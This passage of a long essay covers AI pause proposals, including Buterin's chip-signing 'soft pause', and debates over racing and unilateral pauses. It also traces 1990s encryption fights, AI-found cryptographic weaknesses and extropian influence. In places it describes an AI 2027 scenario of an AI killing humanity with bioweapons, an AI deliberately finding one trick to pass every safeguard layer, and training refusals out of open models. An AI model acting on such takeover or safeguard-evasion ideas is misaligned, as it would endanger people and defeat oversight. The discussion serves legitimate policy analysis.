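If computing were cut by 99%, a one-year pause would allow as much computing as 3.65 days did before, and a two-year pause would allow just over a week's worth. With a 90% cut, one year would allow 36.5 days' worth. Progress would not slow by quite as much, because researchers could still develop new ideas. If better methods tripled what each chip could do over the year, the remaining 1% of computing capacity would end the year doing as much work as 3% did before.

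Buterin argued that one or two years of urgent preparation could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. A hostile AI with a hundredth of the hardware would also be weaker in a direct conflict, since it would be slower and could run fewer copies of itself.

### Whether a decentralist can want a switch

The soft pause would give three institutions a veto over the world's largest computers, which looks like the kind of central control that Buterin opposes. He tried to limit the harm through the design. The signers could stop machines but could not tell anyone how to use them. A government whose chips were part of the system could not shut down its rivals' chips without shutting down its own. Small countries and owners of ordinary computers could ignore the arrangement, and he expected that the inconvenience of weekly signatures would discourage anyone from extending it to laptops.

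But the requirement for three signatures protects people from only one kind of abuse. Permission to run needs all three bodies, so any one of them can shut everything down. If each independently has a 5% chance in a given year of withholding its signature for a bad reason, such as a budget dispute or blackmail, the chance of a needless shutdown is about 14% a year. If two signatures out of three were enough, it would be below 1%. But if each body independently has a 70% chance of recognizing a real emergency, the stricter rule, which Buterin chose and which makes a pause easier, would trigger a shutdown 97% of the time, compared with 78% for the looser one.

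A body with the power to stop the world's AI could also use that power as a threat. Buterin said in early 2025 that merely having the switch would do developers little harm. But the chips that train models also run them, so the more hospitals, banks and software firms rely on AI, the more a signer could demand in return for signing.

Cheating is a bigger problem for a decentralist. Suppose an army secretly keeps 1% of the world's computing power outside the system. Once the pause shuts down 99% of the rest, the army owns about half of the computing power still running. The pause would then have produced the imbalance that d/acc is supposed to prevent, and Buterin himself had warned that cheaters gain an advantage when everyone else stops. Random inspections, which he also proposed, would help, but the inspectors would need access to military sites.

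The proposal fits his principles only as an emergency measure, which is how he offered it. He had asked his followers to choose between monopoly and delay, and the soft pause is meant to bring delay without creating a monopoly. It still requires some central power, but that power is narrow and split among three holders, who cannot use it selectively. This is much less authority than Yudkowsky had wanted for the Sysop.

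### The reply to AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and several colleagues published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. In the worse of its two endings, an AI releases about a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing nearly everyone.

Buterin answered that July in *My response to AI 2027*. He expected AI to develop more slowly than it does in the scenario, but his main criticism was that the attacker's abilities in it grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. The scenario's AI systems have transformed medicine by 2029, and he saw no reason why people with such medicine should be as easy to infect as people are today.

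He estimated that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Instant tests might cut it by a factor of 3 if infected people then stayed at home, and a modest boost to immunity in the nose and lungs by 1.5. Together, these measures would cut it by a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, each would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. But the tests might miss a biological weapon designed to spread undetected, and without them each patient would still infect 2.5 others, so the outbreak would continue. Biological defence against a superintelligence would need detectors that can recognize an organism nobody has seen before.

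He made similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Programmers can use AI to find flaws in their software before attackers do, and a person can have an AI assistant that warns of manipulation. The assistant helps only if it is loyal to the person. Dai had imagined an enemy AI subverting a robot servant without the servant noticing, and an assistant built on the enemy's own model would be subverted from the start.

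If AI 2027 is right about defence, the best hope is that a well-meaning group reaches superintelligence first and uses it to protect everyone. Buterin thought that if ordinary people and smaller countries can defend themselves, such a group is less necessary and more dangerous. He still favoured slowing the most dangerous work, but he concluded that spreading defensive tools widely, including AI models that people can run on their own machines, would make the world safer. Many who worry about superintelligence think wide access makes it less safe.

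### Buterin and Verdon

Guillaume Verdon agrees with much of this. By April 2026, when he and Buterin met for the conversation that a16z published as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, both favoured open models and feared one organization having all the power. Their published views differ on four main points.

One disagreement between Verdon and Buterin is about the purpose of progress. Verdon measures a civilization by the energy it captures and uses. Buterin wants people to be free from interference and to have the knowledge and resources to act on that freedom, so he would consider a richer civilization that left them powerless a failure.

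They also disagree about whether equality among rivals is enough for safety. Verdon wants capabilities to stay roughly equal and expects people to use intelligence to defend against its misuse. Buterin replies that a hundred equally armed parties can still destroy one another if attack is easier than defence. Ordinary economics supports his view. An office that installs air filters also protects visitors who paid nothing for them, and companies tend to buy too little of anything whose benefits go mostly to others, a problem that Hayek's case for markets doesn't resolve.

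Equality may not last in any case. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth speeds up as an AI improves, a small lead widens. For example, if one AI starts 10% more capable than another and each one's growth rate is proportional to its own capability, then by the time the weaker AI is 10 times as capable as it was at the start, the stronger one is 100 times as capable as it was and 11 times as capable as its rival. Verdon thinks physical limits on computing rule out such a sudden widening, which would make both his plan and Buterin's much easier. If he is wrong, defenders who are only a little behind may have no time to use their tools.

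The last disagreement is about a pause. Verdon expects governments to cheat on any agreement. Hardware that stops working without a signature makes cheating harder, since a government would have to secretly build or unlock many chips. Verdon can still object to giving an international body the power to shut chips off, and Buterin's own remarks about the dangers of centralised power support that objection.

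### The quarrel over careful companies

The most recent dispute concerns people who fear superintelligence and build it anyway. In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander published "Against SURA" on LessWrong, coining the name SURA for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, under which companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect others to continue, their worried employees should resign whatever their role, and a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if its rivals keep racing.

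Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. By Mowshowitz's account, he thinks it probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on the fallback, Plan C. In that plan, the companies most concerned with safety stay ahead in the race. Near the dangerous point, they use their lead to pause and make their AI safe, then release it just before less careful rivals catch up. If the concerned companies and engineers had left the field, nobody would have a lead to use this way. Alexander argues that quitting makes sense only on certain assumptions, for instance that Plan C is almost hopeless or that taking part in the race is simply evil. He also thinks quitting would hurt the chances of a global pause.

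The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agreed. His post *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) argued that monitoring and delay cost money, and that a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. He also saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. If he is right, there is more time to negotiate a pause, which weakens the case for giving up on one. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker said his views were independent of it.

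Buterin (2026) replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He found the disagreement uncomfortable because he had admired Alexander since his teens, and he claimed only medium confidence in his own position. His objection was primarily moral. In the 2010s Alexander had urged people to argue with evidence because it works better for those who are right, whereas violence and propaganda work equally well for anyone. Buterin drew from this the broader rule that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same.

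Plan C fails that test. Its reasoning is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good side, so we should build it before the others do. An American nationalist can say the same about China. Buterin compared Alexander's careful version with a crude post by a technology entrepreneur and found that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing." He blamed a change among AI thinkers in the San Francisco area, who had once looked for plans that most of humanity could support but now looked for ones that suited a small group. He also thought that both sides in most conflicts have a good reason to believe they are right, so someone who shows no mercy is usually attacking another decent cause.

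The essay questions whether Plan C would work in practice. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin doubted that a front-runner could stay in control under such pressure or separate an AI's abilities from its safety. If several companies adopted the plan, each might see the others as the threat.

Suppose careful company A is eight months ahead of a reckless company but only one month ahead of another careful company, B. If A and B trust each other, A can spend eight months on safety. Otherwise, A has one month before B overtakes it, even if B means well. Plan C therefore depends on an agreement between companies that have just spent years racing each other.

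Buterin also complained that plans for sharing the wealth from AI focus on citizens of the AI company's own country and give everyone else no enforceable claim, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). This was one reason he sympathized with laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models, since a country that can run a model itself does not depend on a foreign company's goodwill.

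His alternatives include the usual d/acc measures and a "transparent sandbox", in which different countries would each hold part of a model's weights so that no organization had them all. That idea conflicts with publishing weights, which would let anyone download the whole model. The two proposals presumably address different worries, since he ends the essay with what he would do if he were more afraid of superintelligence and of open weights. He offered SURA as one option for employees who think their work is too dangerous, along with leaving quietly or moving to work that is wholly for the public good.

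*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply on X, in which he said that he too wanted bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the careful companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree, but he had never thought that people who try and fail to reach a bargain should then press the better side to surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

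This is a fair answer to the charge that he had abandoned his principles. Everyone could follow the rule "Seek a mutual pause, and do not disarm alone if it fails" without disaster, as long as each side can check whether the others have stopped. Buterin's objection is much stronger when nobody can check, because every company will then conclude that the bargaining has failed and that it should be the one to win.

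Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thought the comparison with Ukraine left out what makes AI different. Pace instead imagined drug cartels arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arming to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. A government that defeated the cartels would hardly reward the citizens. Victory for the better side is good or at least tolerable in Alexander's examples, while the project in Pace's example is a threat whoever carries it out.

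The right comparison depends largely on how much safer the careful companies are. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 40% if a reckless company builds superintelligence first, 20% if a careful one does and 5% under a global pause. If everyone stays in the race, there is a 10% chance of a pause, and otherwise each kind of company is equally likely to win. The overall risk is then 27.5%. If the careful companies stop, a reckless one wins unless there is a pause. Stopping therefore reduces the risk only if it raises the chance of a pause from 10% to more than about 36%. If a careful company's AI carries a 35% risk instead, that threshold falls to about 16%. These calculations leave out the time that racing uses up, which is another argument for stopping.

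Mowshowitz said Alexander's strongest point was the uncertainty about Plan A, but he did not accept that helping one plan must hurt the other. A well-known researcher who resigns and explains why may make both politicians and the remaining companies more careful.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accused Alexander of attacking a weak version of the unilateral pause. Irving would have a company stop its work on more powerful models, move the staff to safety and products, and start again if nobody followed. A company with a six-month lead that waited two months would lose at most a third of it. Every company could adopt this policy at once with good results, so it passes Buterin's test and answers much of Alexander's complaint about surrender. Irving also thought Alexander had oversimplified the game theory. A conditional pause is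 not always easier to get from a company than a unilateral one, because the company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do.

A mutual pause would need some way to make that evidence clearer, and Alexander and Buterin have similar ideas for this. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the rules Plan A would impose. Chip factories, large buyers and datacentres would register with the government and accept inspections, and chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time. Buterin's switch would also let a single signer stop the machines, but he would give one of the signatures to a body with no military ties, and no signer could keep its own datacentres running while the rest were shut down.

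## Arguments from the encryption disputes in AI regulation, 1991 to 2026

Buterin's soft pause and Alexander's Plan A would both build official control into privately owned chips. The American government tried something similar in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting the police decrypt them. Cypherpunks and their allies defeated Clipper and, by 2000, most other American controls on encryption. People who oppose AI regulation now use the same arguments: code is speech, nobody can take back published software, and governments cannot control mathematics. These arguments apply much better to published models than to the training of new ones.

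### The first dispute

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had tried since the 1970s to keep strong cryptography out of public hands. Rid (2016) describes how its staff pressured academic publishers and warned cryptographers that presenting their research could have legal consequences. In 1979 the agency's director, Bobby Inman, said that "unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters" would seriously damage American intelligence. But in 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had secretly found the method now called RSA, and in 1977 three academics at MIT had found it again.

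Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released the encryption program PGP in June 1991, the year a Senate bill called for communications systems that let the government read messages. He wrote, "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." Copies soon went abroad over the internet. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so in 1993 the Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann for exporting arms without a licence. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone overseas could scan back into a computer. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

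Each Clipper chip had a secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. During a call, the chip sent a field of data that the police could use to identify which key to request. The chip at the other end rejected any field that failed a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, pointed out that the checksum had only 65,536 possible values. A caller could try random fields until one passed, which took less than an hour on average, and then use the chip to encrypt calls that the police could not decrypt. Hardly anyone bought Clipper telephones.

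Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court after officials told him he needed an arms licence to publish an encryption program he had written. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which John Gilmore of the Cypherpunks had co-founded, supported his case. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel found no "meaningful difference" between a computer language and German or French. A federal appeals court ruled two to one in 1999 that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning that they required official permission before someone could speak. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, with no firm deadline for a decision and no review by a judge.

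The appeals judges did not hold that all software is expressive, and wrote that "much of it surely is not". They then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore never became binding precedent, although another appeals court ruled that year that the constitution protects source code. Commercial pressure did at least as much as the courts to loosen the rules, because online shops and banks needed strong encryption and American software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals.

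### Who applies the arguments to AI

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered only the most expensive models. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an "unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. This duty would have extended to some versions that other people had modified. Opponents argued that no company would publish a model's weights if it might be liable for what strangers did with them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the bill would "shackle open-source development". Supporters replied that developers would have to be able to shut down only the copies they still controlled.

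Perry Metzger, who had posted to both the extropian and Cypherpunks lists, chaired Alliance for the Future, a group that campaigned against the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". His objection did not draw on cypherpunk arguments.

Some opponents of regulation also wanted courts to treat weights as speech. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued against this in an April 2024 Lawfare essay, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. PGP's source code fitted in a book, and a programmer could read it to learn how the program worked. Printed at four characters per parameter and 3,000 characters a page, the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model would fill 96 million pages, and nobody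 could learn anything by reading them. Defenders of open weights can answer that scientists study weights with software and publish what they find. But even if weights are speech, a court could allow some controls. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration turned to export control, which had been the government's main weapon against PGP. It issued a rule requiring a licence to send abroad the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. The encryption rules of the 1990s were stricter, since they covered source code even after its author had posted it online. The Trump administration withdrew the new rule in May 2025, two days before companies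 had to start complying, and said it would have "stifled American innovation". In 2024 a Commerce Department agency had concluded that there was not enough evidence to restrict open weights, and had recommended watching for new dangers instead. European law exempts open models from some paperwork, but not those it presumes to carry systemic risk, which include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

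Montana went furthest in the other direction. Its Right to Compute Act of April 2025 requires any state restriction on the private use of computers for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The definition of computing resources includes cryptography and machine learning. The sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, also sponsored a 2023 law that protected cryptocurrency miners from local bans and discriminatory electricity prices. Miners and AI companies both run warehouses of chips that use a lot of power, and some mining companies have converted their sites to AI. The act lets officials deal with nuisances from datacentres, and it requires a risk policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. It does not bind the federal government.

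Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI in December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced one. If courts treated published weights as speech, the approval requirement would be a prior restraint. The judges' complaints in *Bernstein* suggest that it would need clear criteria, a short deadline for the decision and a quick appeal to a judge to have a chance of surviving in court.

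### Copies, chips and attacks

A model, like a program, cannot be recalled once it is published. PGP remained available whatever happened to Zimmermann, and a company that takes a model off its website cannot delete the copies people have downloaded. Cypherpunks concluded that controls were pointless, while supporters of AI regulation conclude that someone must check a model before its release. They can add that PGP's users wanted each corrected version, whereas someone using a model to design a weapon will keep the old one. Advocates of open weights reply that checking an American model achieves little if people can download a similar one from China. This reply is convincing for a model that only matches what is already public, but not for the first model that gives people a dangerous new ability.

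The need for hardware gives AI regulators an advantage that PGP's opponents lacked. Any personal computer could encrypt a message, so May was right that a ban would have to reach into nearly all of them. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and they need scarce chips and very large data centers to do it, so a training rule intrudes on far fewer people. Defenders of a right to compute answer that decentralized training may weaken such rules, and that a fixed compute limit covers more people as chips improve.

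The argument is stronger for models that have already been trained. At 4 bits per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 36 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an expensive home computer. To stop people from running it, a government would have to search private machines, as May described.

Encryption also differs from AI in that it hurts nobody by itself. The police complained that it hid criminals, but the crime was always a separate act. An AI model can do part of the crime, for example by finding a flaw in a hospital's software and writing the program that exploits it. Supporters of open weights answer that the hospital can use the same model to find the flaw first, and that otherwise it would depend on a few companies for protection. Whether this defense works depends on how fast repairs reach the people who need them. Programmers can often fix a single flaw in days, but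 a weakness in the mathematics of encryption could affect millions of systems that take years to replace.

### AI against encryption

That danger became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that Anthropic researchers had found with an AI model. Neither attack affected a system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used secret-key cipher.

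The next discoveries did affect such systems. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They said there was no immediate threat to the public and did not name the systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Early versions of PGP relied on RSA, and Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the NSA and technology companies issued warnings on 2 December.

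To make an elliptic-curve key, a computer takes a fixed point on a curve and adds it to itself a secret number of times, using a special kind of addition. The result is the public key. It is hard to work backwards from the public key to the secret number. For Bitcoin's 256-bit keys, the best published method needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a computer running 10¹⁵ steps a second about 10 million billion years. A method that needed only 2⁶⁴ steps would take the same computer about five hours. Dai warned in 1997 that encryption protects the weak only if no such shortcut exists.

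Pimpale (2026) had warned in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that public-key encryption rests on shaky mathematical assumptions. Secret-key ciphers such as AES rest on different assumptions that look stronger. If AI broke every public-key method but left those ciphers intact, two strangers could no longer agree on a key over an open line. They would have to meet or trust a courier, and Rid notes that this problem favoured large organizations for centuries. Programmers could still build digital signatures out of simpler functions, so people could keep holding money under a pseudonym. But a stranger could no longer send an encrypted message to a remailer, and crypto anarchy depended on such messages.

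Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. Most of these standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, however, Anthropic had published a separate quantum attack on certain lattices. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, stressed that this attack concerned the new generation of mathematical puzzles, not the current one. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, but people who upgrade are still exchanging one unproved assumption for another. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore considers the ability to switch algorithms quickly a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm.

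### The NSA's request

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. The agency was also considering a first look at important results and security clearances for people doing sensitive work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. In a joint statement that did not mention a pause, two of the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop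 new attacks.

In the 1990s the government wanted the public to have weaker encryption. It now urges everyone to adopt stronger encryption and wants to limit research on breaking it. But the NSA still breaks codes, and seeing a new weakness first would give it time to exploit the weakness before anyone else could fix it.

VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the process to "a secret regulatory regime". Bernstein could sue because he wanted to publish and knew which rule stopped him, but when a company agrees to a private request, nobody sues, so no judge reviews the decision.

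OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a16z's podcast that how such work proceeds, and who sees the results, is a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make". The security expert Christopher Soghoian took the cypherpunk side, telling Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that ciphers earn trust by surviving attack, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

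History supports her doubts about secrecy. RSA stayed secret for only about four years after GCHQ found it, and Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses independently. Some estimates cited by Reuters put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will probably take longer. A rival could therefore find the same weaknesses before most people are safe.

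The best argument for the NSA's request is that defenders already know they must replace the old systems. Developing more attacks on those systems would add little warning, and thieves could steal the attacks. But designers also need to know how much AI can improve attacks on the new systems so that they can choose keys that are long enough. A narrower pause could cover research on the old systems and leave research on their replacements unrestricted.

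Open weights make the problem harder. A company can train a closed model to refuse to attack encryption and block users who try, but people who download an open model can train the refusal out of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that some new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead.

### Proofs as a defence

Buterin thinks AI can also help defenders by writing proofs that software is secure. A programmer first states a rule that the program must always obey, such as that nobody can withdraw more than their balance. The DAO was ruined because it lacked this rule. The AI then writes the program and a proof that the program obeys the rule for every possible input. Ordinary testing tries only some inputs, and an attacker needs to find just one that the testers missed. A small, separate program checks each step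 of the proof, so users do not have to trust the AI that wrote it.

Such a proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. *some notes about anthropics new results (2026)* makes this point about Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, where human experts often still have to confirm that a theorem means what its author intended. Many proofs about cryptographic software also assume that the underlying mathematical problem is hard. A proof that a Bitcoin wallet checks signatures correctly would remain valid even if somebody learned to forge them.

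## How far the later movements descend from the early lists

People who oppose AI regulation often argue as the cypherpunks did, but they did not necessarily learn the arguments from them. Both groups may have read the same older writer or faced the same sort of government. Better evidence of influence would be a person who belonged to both groups, a donation, a borrowed term, or a later writer who acknowledges having read the earlier ones. On that evidence, the early lists strongly influenced AI safety and helped to produce Bitcoin, but had little direct influence on effective accelerationism.

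### From the extropian list to Washington

Perry Metzger is the clearest personal link between the extropians and the campaign against AI regulation. In May 2001 More confirmed that Metzger had started the Extropians list, and pointed to 1991 in the institute's history. He recalled that Metzger had once posted constantly but then went "cold turkey". Metzger was running the cryptography list when Nakamoto announced Bitcoin there in the autumn of 2008. Seventeen days later Metzger (2008), in *ADMIN*, ended the discussion because he thought people would do better to write papers than to keep "rehashing things back and forth". In 2014 CryptoCoinsNews quoted him describing himself as a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist".

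Ten years later he was chairman of Alliance for the Future, the group that fought California's SB 1047. The group's *About Us* page lists Guillaume Verdon, the co-founder of e/acc, as one of its three board members. So an extropian and an accelerationist did work together, but only about two years after e/acc began.

Extropian ideas are harder to find in what the group published. In its manifesto, Alliance for the Future asks for "regulation with a scalpel, not a hammer" and wants the law to punish fraud or identity theft whatever tools the criminal used. It points out that nobody punishes every C++ programmer when one of them writes a program to defraud people. The extropians would have agreed. But the group also wants American technological supremacy, a better-equipped military and public money for open-source AI, which a market anarchist would not normally ask a government to provide.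 The manifesto quotes Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, but no extropian. Metzger's position links one extropian to the group, but does not show that he brought its programme from extropianism.

Max More's case is simpler because he has made much the same argument for over twenty years. In his 2023 essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", he applied the thinking behind his Proactionary Principle to AI. David Wood objected in *The rise of AI* (2023) that More seemed to offer humanity a choice only between stopping advanced AI out of fear and hurrying towards its benefits. Wood is a transhumanist and chairs the London Futurists, so this was a disagreement between people who largely share the same hopes.

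### Four old subscribers disagree

On 9 January 2026 More, Anders Sandberg, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, a designer who once led the Extropy Institute, met online to debate AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that More stressed the risk of not building artificial general intelligence (AGI), since everyone alive is dying of old age and AGI might help. Yudkowsky had used the same argument for haste in 2000. He now held that anyone who built a superintelligence with current methods would kill everybody, because nobody understands what happens inside the models. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb datacentres in countries that refused to comply. He would consider humanity's survival a success even if the treaty led to a conventional war.

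The others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards. Engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because the holes in one slice rarely line up with the holes in the next. If four safeguards each independently catch 90% of failures, only one failure in 10,000 gets past them all. But an AI that is looking for weaknesses may find one trick that works on every layer, and then four safeguards are no better than one. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether the danger is accidental failure or an AI that deliberately tries to get past the safeguards.

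Vita-More told the others, "We've known each other for decades," and "We're not aligned." The reporter, who openly supports the pro-AI side, thought the event felt like a revival of the old list. It was not entirely clear who had influenced whom, since Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the "paperclip maximizer". This imaginary AI turns everything, including people, into paperclips because nobody gave it a better goal. Bostrom later made the example famous.

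Members of the early lists do not share a position on AI. Yudkowsky wants an international halt, and Wei Dai has wanted a long delay for different reasons. More and Metzger oppose restrictions. Giulio Prisco has moved further towards acceleration. In Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, he writes that he used to find the list's technology timelines unrealistically optimistic, but that the AI revolution has made him far more hopeful about rapid progress.

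The extropians' largest personal influence may have been on the companies that build AI. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025) is a history by a former administrator of the list, who worked from 2001 to 2003 at the AI company a2i2 with Shane Legg and Peter Voss, who introduced the 2026 debate. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. That year he and his co-founder Demis Hassabis approached Peter Thiel at a conference held by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman enjoys teasing Yudkowsky, but the meeting with Thiel did happen. This is good evidence of influence, though the effect was the opposite of what Yudkowsky later wanted.

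### Cryptocurrency money on both sides

Cryptocurrency made some of its early supporters very rich, and they have paid for opposite sides of the argument about AI.

| When | Who paid | Who received it | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2017–18 | Vitalik Buterin | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $763,970 in ether |
| May 2021 | Buterin | MIRI | About $4.4 million in ether |
| 2021 | An anonymous cryptocurrency investor | MIRI | About $15.6 million in a coin called MKR |
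| 2021 | Buterin | Future of Life Institute | Shiba Inu coins valued at about $665 million |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Many projects, including AI safety | About $160 million committed |
| 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others | Leading the Future | About $125 million |

Buterin's first gift made up about 30% of what MIRI raised in that winter's appeal. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute a large share of his holdings in Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose anonymous creators had sent him half of all the coins without asking. Selling many of the coins lowered their price, so the gift was worth less in practice than on paper, but it still made the institute one of the richest organizations concerned with AI risk. In March 2023 the institute published the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models.

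One can trace this money back to the early lists with few gaps. Nick Szabo came up with smart contracts, Buterin built Ethereum to run them, Ethereum made him rich, and he gave some of the proceeds to the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded. But Buterin's own opinion of AI determined where the money went. Other people who got rich in the same industry have spent their money opposing regulation, so one cannot tell which side people will support from knowing that they made their fortunes in cryptocurrency.

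The FTX Future Fund has a different history. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist before he got involved in cryptocurrency, and his moral ideas came from academic philosophy. As a student he met the philosopher William MacAskill, who was encouraging people to take well-paid jobs and give the money away. Bankman-Fried later went into cryptocurrency trading, which paid very well, to earn money to give away.

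The fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. Its staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, about $8 billion short of what it owed its customers. The company had secretly lent their deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic, a stake that its bankruptcy administrators sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. One of the biggest donors to connect cryptocurrency with AI safety had ignored the main lesson the cypherpunks drew about money. FTX's customers lost access to their money because they had trusted a company to hold it, which Szabo had warned against.

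Leading the Future is a political committee founded in August 2025 that spends against candidates who favour strict AI laws, especially state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. It is modelled on Fairshake, a committee funded mainly by the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple and by Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections, including some $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, who lost his seat. Andreessen Horowitz is a major donor to both committees, and the political strategist Josh Vlasto has worked for both. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

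The evidence of influence is strong here, but it concerns a method of winning elections. Timothy May had dismissed elections as a waste of libertarians' energy. A committee that spends $125 million on congressional races has little in common with his view, even if some of its donors made money from inventions he hoped for.

### Extropic, and what the founders of e/acc had read

The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, looks like a tribute to the extropians. BetaKit's *Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic secures over $14 million* reports that the company was previously called Qyber, so the new name was a deliberate choice. Its early investors included Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of Coinbase, and Garry Tan of Y Combinator.

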